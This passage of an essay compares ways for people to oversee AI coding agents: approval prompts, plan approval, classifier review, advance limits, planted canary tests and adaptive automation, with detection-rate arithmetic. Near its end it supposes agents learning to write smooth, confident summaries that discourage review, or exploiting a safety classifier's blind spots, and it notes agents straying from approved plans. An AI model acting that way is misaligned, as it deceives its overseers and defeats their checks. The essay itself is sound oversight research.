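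A user approves a plan once, before the work starts. Claude Code users reject plans much more often than single actions, though this may be partly because plans have more wrong with them. However, the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the agent meets an obstacle and takes another route, it is no longer doing what the user approved. Plan approval therefore needs software that compares the agent's actions with the plan and asks the user for approval again when they differ.

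A third method is to ask for human approval only before actions that can't be undone. This makes sense because a later check can still help with most other actions. The evidence that it saves time is better than the evidence that it makes people more careful. In Yan's experiment, participants who no longer saw most of the harmless requests did not block more of the unwanted ones. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, and a series of reversible actions can still do lasting harm.

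For the reversible actions, Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent completes a unit of work and then shows all its changes together. The reviewer can then see how the changes fit together, which is hard to see when each one comes in a separate prompt.

### Automated review with a human fallback

In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, the strongest result for any of the options. However, this result comes from one study by the company that built the classifier. The main objection is that nobody checks the commands the classifier lets through, but the earlier results suggest that people would miss most of the dangerous ones too.

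Automated review also changes what the human fallback sees. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89 per cent of dangerous requests and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones. Out of every 1,000 requests, it blocks about 0.9 dangerous and 5 harmless ones. If it passes these to a person, the share that are dangerous is

0.89 ÷ (0.89 + 5.0) ≈ 15 per cent.

The person now sees about six requests instead of 1,000, and roughly one in seven is dangerous. Research on rare targets suggests that this person would be much more alert than someone who reviews everything.

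However, a user who can overrule the classifier can approve dangerous requests that it blocked. If the user approved half of them, the share stopped would fall from 89 to 44.5 per cent. It is safer for the agent to look for another way to do the task first and ask the user only if it can't find one.

Sterz and colleagues describe another way to divide the work, for tasks with a fixed list of possible answers. The machine narrows the list to a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If one answer is left, the machine goes ahead with it, and if several are left, a person picks one. On some tasks, people were more accurate when they could choose only from the machine's set. The method doesn't transfer directly to AI agents, because there is no fixed list of what an agent might do next.

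### Setting limits in advance

The great advantage of limits enforced by software is that they work even when no one is watching. A coding agent with no access to the live customer database can't delete it. The main objection is that someone has to foresee what to forbid and then set up the limits. Many Claude Code users have instead written permission rules so broad that they restrict very little.

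Baum and colleagues have developed this idea into a theory of "anticipatory oversight". They start from Sheridan's five functions. Monitoring is the one that people find hardest to do well for long, and watching an agent's every step defeats the purpose of having one. They therefore move most of the supervisor's effort to planning and teaching, which come before the agent acts, and to learning, which comes afterwards. For the research leader whose agent handles correspondence, this might look as follows:

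| Function | What happens |
|---|---|
| Plan | The leader decides what the agent is for, and that students take priority over journalists |
| Teach | The leader writes down the limits, the values behind them and the conditions under which the agent must ask |
| Monitor | Software watches for those conditions, so the leader doesn't have to read every email |
| Intervene | The leader takes over when a condition is met, for instance when the agent is very uncertain |
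| Learn | The leader reviews the pattern of replies and revises the instructions |

Baum and colleagues call the written instructions a "normative agenda". It doesn't have to be complete at the start, because each review is supposed to reveal something the leader cared about but hadn't written down. Suppose several people ask for an unpublished manuscript, and the agent sends it to each of them for a sensible reason. After half a dozen emails, confidential work is circulating far more widely than the leader would have allowed. The leader could then add a rule against sharing unpublished manuscripts.

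Such patterns are easier to see in a good summary than in the emails themselves. If the agent had declined 18 of 20 requests from students and 5 of 20 from everyone else, the leader could spot the problem at a glance.

The theory has four failure modes:

- Specification failure: the leader forgets to write that students matter.
- Translation failure: the system can't turn the written instruction into something that the agent can use.
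- Compliance failure: the agent has the instruction but doesn't follow it.
- Inspection failure: nobody reads the record, or the record doesn't show the pattern.

The leader is at fault for a careless agenda or a skipped review, and the provider is responsible for translation and compliance. Baum and colleagues add that the leader has a duty, separate from blame, to give the people affected an explanation even if the agenda was reasonable and the harm was unforeseeable.

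They also admit that the procedure could create an "illusion of control", in which an organisation produces agendas and inspection records without changing what its agent does. The procedure takes a lot of the supervisor's time, and by the time a review reveals a harmful pattern, some of the harm has already happened.

No experiment has tested anticipatory oversight as a whole. Research on vigilance and complacency provides good support for its argument for reducing live monitoring. It is less clear that people will do the reviews well, since someone who skims permission prompts may also skim a weekly report. Baum and colleagues think their approach is compatible with Article 14, but that current agents probably don't meet its technical requirements. They conclude that organisations should delay high-risk uses until agents meet them.

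### Planting test cases

To check whether airport X-ray screeners are still paying attention, software adds the image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag. The screener learns straight afterwards that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations test reviewers of AI agents in the same way, by planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in an agent's output. A reviewer who missed too many could be given a break, a different task or more training.

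The method measures detection and may also improve it, as practice with feedback did in Wolfe's experiments. It is hard to show that the airport tests help screeners find real weapons, because nobody knows how many they miss.

Measuring one person takes a long time. If a reviewer catches a share p of n test cases, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At a detection rate of 50%, the margin of error is ±22 percentage points with 20 tests and ±10 points with 100. If one in 100 prompts is a test, a developer who answers 50 prompts a day would need 200 working days to see 100 tests. An organisation can therefore measure a team's combined detection rate fairly quickly, but a few weeks of results are not enough to judge an individual.

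Even one test in every 100 requests may make reviewers more careful than usual. If one request in 1,000 is really dangerous, the tests make reviewers see eleven times as many dangerous-looking requests as before, so the measured rate applies only while the tests continue. It also applies only if the tests resemble real dangers, including subtle ones. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate their staff.

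### Friction, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues also want to slow reviewers down at the right moments. Reviewers might record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" before they approve something important. This approach has some experimental support. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures with 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance on an AI's wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so a company that competes for users has a reason to leave them out. Adding these steps to every prompt would also bring back the problem of too many prompts.

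Rotation and enforced breaks are meant to reduce fatigue. A break helped Mackworth's participants, but it probably helps less when people have stopped reading prompts because the agent is nearly always right.

Regular work without AI is meant to preserve the skills that people need to judge an agent's work. Bainbridge recommended the same for plant operators. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, better programmers found more hidden defects, so the aim is sensible. But the evidence lacks a comparison between people who practise and people who don't. The main objection is that every hour of practice uses up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

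### Handing work back at intervals

In adaptive automation, the machine temporarily hands part of its job back to the person. It may do so on a schedule or when the person's performance falls.

In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested whether people monitor automation better after briefly doing the task by hand. They used a flight simulator like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. During the first 40 minutes, participants missed most failures of the automated engine monitor. One group then monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes. In a second group, only the people who had been performing poorly did so. Afterwards, both groups detected significantly more of the automation's failures than participants whose engine monitoring had stayed automated throughout.

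This is better evidence than exists for rotation or unaided practice with AI agents, because the experiment measured whether people caught later failures. But the task was simple enough for anyone to take over immediately, unlike an agent's half-finished work. A badly timed handover may also cause mistakes itself. The method would suit small, separate tasks better. For example, a developer could fix every tenth bug by hand.

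### How the options compare

| Option | Does it work if nobody is paying attention? | Evidence so far | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | No | Poor results with rare dangers | Short tasks with few, consequential steps |
| Approving plans | No | Users reject more plans, but nobody knows how many bad ones they miss | Large tasks with an unclear goal |
| Approving only irreversible actions | No | Saves time; no sign yet of better detection | Payments, deletions, messages to other people |
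| Automated review | Yes, apart from the fallback | Strong result in one company's study | Frequent, routine actions |
| Limits in advance | Yes, if software enforces them | Sound in principle; the full theory is untested | Any harm that someone can foresee |
| Planted test cases | They reveal that nobody is | Good as a measure; less certain as a remedy | Teams that review many requests |
| Friction, rotation and practice | No, but they may restore attention or skill | Some support for friction; little for the others with AI agents | High-stakes work where people must judge |
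| Adaptive automation | No, but it may restore attention | Good laboratory evidence from a simple task | Small tasks that a person can do at once |

The options that don't depend on human attention work clearly better for dangers that people can specify beforehand. They help least when an agent misinterprets what its user wanted. The agent may break no rules and do nothing that a classifier would flag as dangerous, so a person is still needed to notice the mistake.

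### Supporting the overseer or automating the review

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the mental needs of overseers as much weight as an agent's capability. Anthropic has instead moved most routine approvals from users to a classifier.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that constant prompts lead to approval fatigue, and that people should save their attention for decisions that need it. They also propose automated checks, but only for properties that "do not require judgement". Anthropic goes further by using a classifier to judge whether an action is dangerous in its context.

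They also disagree about the long-term effects on people. Mitchell and colleagues think better tools aren't enough, because the people who use them lose the habit of judging. They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that discourage a close look. Automated review weakens this loop by removing many of the approvals, but an agent trained on the classifier's verdicts might learn to exploit the classifier's blind spots.

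One measurement would settle much of the dispute. Let c be the share of dangerous actions that the classifier blocks, and h the share of the remaining ones that a person catches. Together they stop

c + (1 − c) × h.

In Anthropic's study, c was 89 per cent and h was about 5 per cent. If the measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose could raise h to 50 per cent, the total share of dangerous actions caught would rise from 89.6 to 94.5 per cent, and the number that get through would fall by nearly half.

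To find out, researchers could give one group of developers automated review alone, and another the same review with friction, breaks and regular unaided work. They would plant rare requests of a kind the classifier is known to miss, and measure h at the start and after six months. They would also have to count the harmless requests people refuse and the total time taken. A rise in h from 5 to 50 per cent would be obvious with a few dozen tests per group, but a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would take more than 400 per group to detect.

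If h stayed near 5 per cent in both groups, Anthropic's approach would be better for routine actions. If the measures raised h and it stayed high, they would be justified wherever a single missed action could do serious damage. If h fell over the six months only among developers without the measures, Mitchell and colleagues would have their first direct evidence that overseeing agents makes people worse at oversight.
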